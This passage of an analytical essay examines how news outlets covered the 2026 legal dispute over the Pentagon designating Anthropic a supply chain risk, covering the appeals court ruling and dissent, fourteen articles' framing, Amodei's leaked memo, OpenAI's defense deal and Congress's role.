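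Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that the majority's reading could make any contractor a security risk if it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. That might include a satellite company that licensed its images for disaster relief but not for targeting.

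The government's case had started in the exploitation frame, but by the May hearing it was also partly about reliability, as Anthropic's had been from the start. Katsas suggested setting aside the fear of a remote kill switch and said, "The model is unpredictable," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, stressed trust and the "very real prospect of new red lines." If Claude is too unpredictable for the Pentagon to depend on in its ordinary work, it is surely too unpredictable to choose targets alone, which was one of the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow.

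On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The California ruling concerns a separate designation, so Anthropic's victory there did not remove the one that the appeals court upheld.

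### How fourteen articles told the story

Headlines and selected passages from fourteen articles give a rough idea of what readers learned about the dispute. Three of the articles are from trade outlets, four from Lawfare and seven from general or business news. None are from DefenseScoop, War on the Rocks or the major national newspapers, so the sample can suggest differences between kinds of outlet but not measure them.

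Most of the fourteen articles led with the dispute rather than a danger posed by weapons. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'* quoted at length from Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contain far more about arrogance and ideology than about software. The Associated Press story *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) called the move unprecedented. Both headlines put all or part of the label in quotation marks, which kept the reporters from endorsing it.

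Defense One examined the government's reasoning more closely. It observed that Hegseth's statement was based on Anthropic's "stance" and not on a model failure, leaked intelligence or a technical vulnerability. Lin made much the same point five months later, with access to the government's records. Defense One also quoted an unnamed official on a practical problem mostly absent from the courtroom arguments. A command that has given one company's model its combat data will get better results from that model than from a rival's, which makes it harder to switch suppliers.

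The other specialist articles concentrated on law and contracts. MeriTalk, which covers federal technology, explained in April that the appeals court's refusal to pause the designation kept contractors from using Claude on defense work. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), published at Lawfare, described the petition and the 2018 law behind it. Another Lawfare article set out both sides' claims in the California case, including the government's concern about undisclosed guardrails.

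Two later Lawfare pieces were closer to argument. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words supported a different reading. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

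The general outlets were better at describing what the companies and officials disagreed about. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) summarized the two restrictions and the demand for "all lawful purposes" in a few lines. Axios had explained in February that this kind of blacklisting usually falls on companies from adversary countries, such as Huawei. In May it pointed out that opacity is not unique to Claude, which readers would not have learned from the judges' questions alone. Fortune (2026) reported on March 7 that the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the Iran war, where AI was helping identify potential targets.

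None of this shows that general reporters understood the subject better. A Lawfare reader probably wants to know which statute applies, and a Fortune reader probably wants to know why a large company is in trouble. But with the work divided this way, neither group of reporters adequately covered what the Pentagon's policy already allowed.

In late February, DW quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The autonomy directive does not ban such weapons, although a reader could easily take his statement for a description of the rules.

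Of the passages compared, one from Fortune (2026) on February 27 came closest to identifying the problem, noting that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous" or "surveillance." The article's headline, however, was about the Pentagon calling Amodei a liar with a God complex. The definitions of "autonomous" do differ. Amodei meant weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely," which probably excludes the supervised weapons that the directive also counts as autonomous. If so, Anthropic was asking for less than readers who knew the directive might assume.

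### Publicity as evidence

Usually the only sign that coverage affected the Pentagon is the order of events, but in this case an official put the connection in writing. Michael gave several reasons in his memorandum why the risk posed by Anthropic had grown, including that the company insisted on its terms and had begun acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin treated this as direct evidence that Anthropic's public statements had helped cause the designation. The appeals court rejected that explanation and attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute.

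Even on Lin's reading, this is evidence about how Anthropic used the press, but little evidence about how reporters framed the story. Michael objected to a supplier airing a negotiation in public, not to an outlet describing autonomous weapons as unreliable or dangerous, and friendlier headlines might have annoyed him just as much.

As the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military. Within hours, Amodei wrote to his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater," and that much of their messaging was "straight up lies." The Information, a technology news site, published the leaked message on March 4, and Amodei apologized the next day. Government lawyers later cited the article as a sign of Anthropic's hostility, but Lin noted that it appeared the day after the Pentagon made its decision.

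The leak encouraged readers to see OpenAI's agreement as part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. AiNews' *Pentagon Labels Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk as OpenAI Revises Defense AI Deal* covered the two companies together and reported that the dispute over surveillance safeguards had forced OpenAI to revise its terms. Those terms are better evidence of the Pentagon's position than Amodei's opinion of them. If OpenAI obtained limits similar to Anthropic's, the Pentagon was willing to accept such limits and objected mainly to Anthropic enforcing them. If it did not, the Pentagon got the unrestricted access it had demanded. Some people in the industry did not see the matter as a contest between companies, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic.

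### Congress and the meaning of "lawful"

Broadcasters also presented the dispute as a confrontation. PBS called it a "standoff," and NBC described Anthropic drawing "two lines in the sand," in passages that Tech Policy Press reproduced. That description is accurate, and a deadline of 5 p.m. on a Friday makes a good story, but presenting only two parties encourages the audience to pick a side. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University, writing in *Expert Comment*, instead attributed the dispute to failures of governance with consequences well beyond Washington.

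The complaint that Congress was sidelined has some force, because the dispute was over a clause permitting "any lawful use", and what that clause allows depends on the law. Amodei said in his statement that the law on surveillance was out of date and that buying Americans' records had drawn opposition from both parties in Congress. The main limit on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite or waive, so a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" is largely leaving the rules on those weapons to its customer.

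The headlines of February and March 2026 gave readers little reason to think that Congress could settle the dispute, though some trade outlets followed the defense bills in June. If the Senate committee's draft became law, its limits would apply no matter which company's model the Pentagon used.
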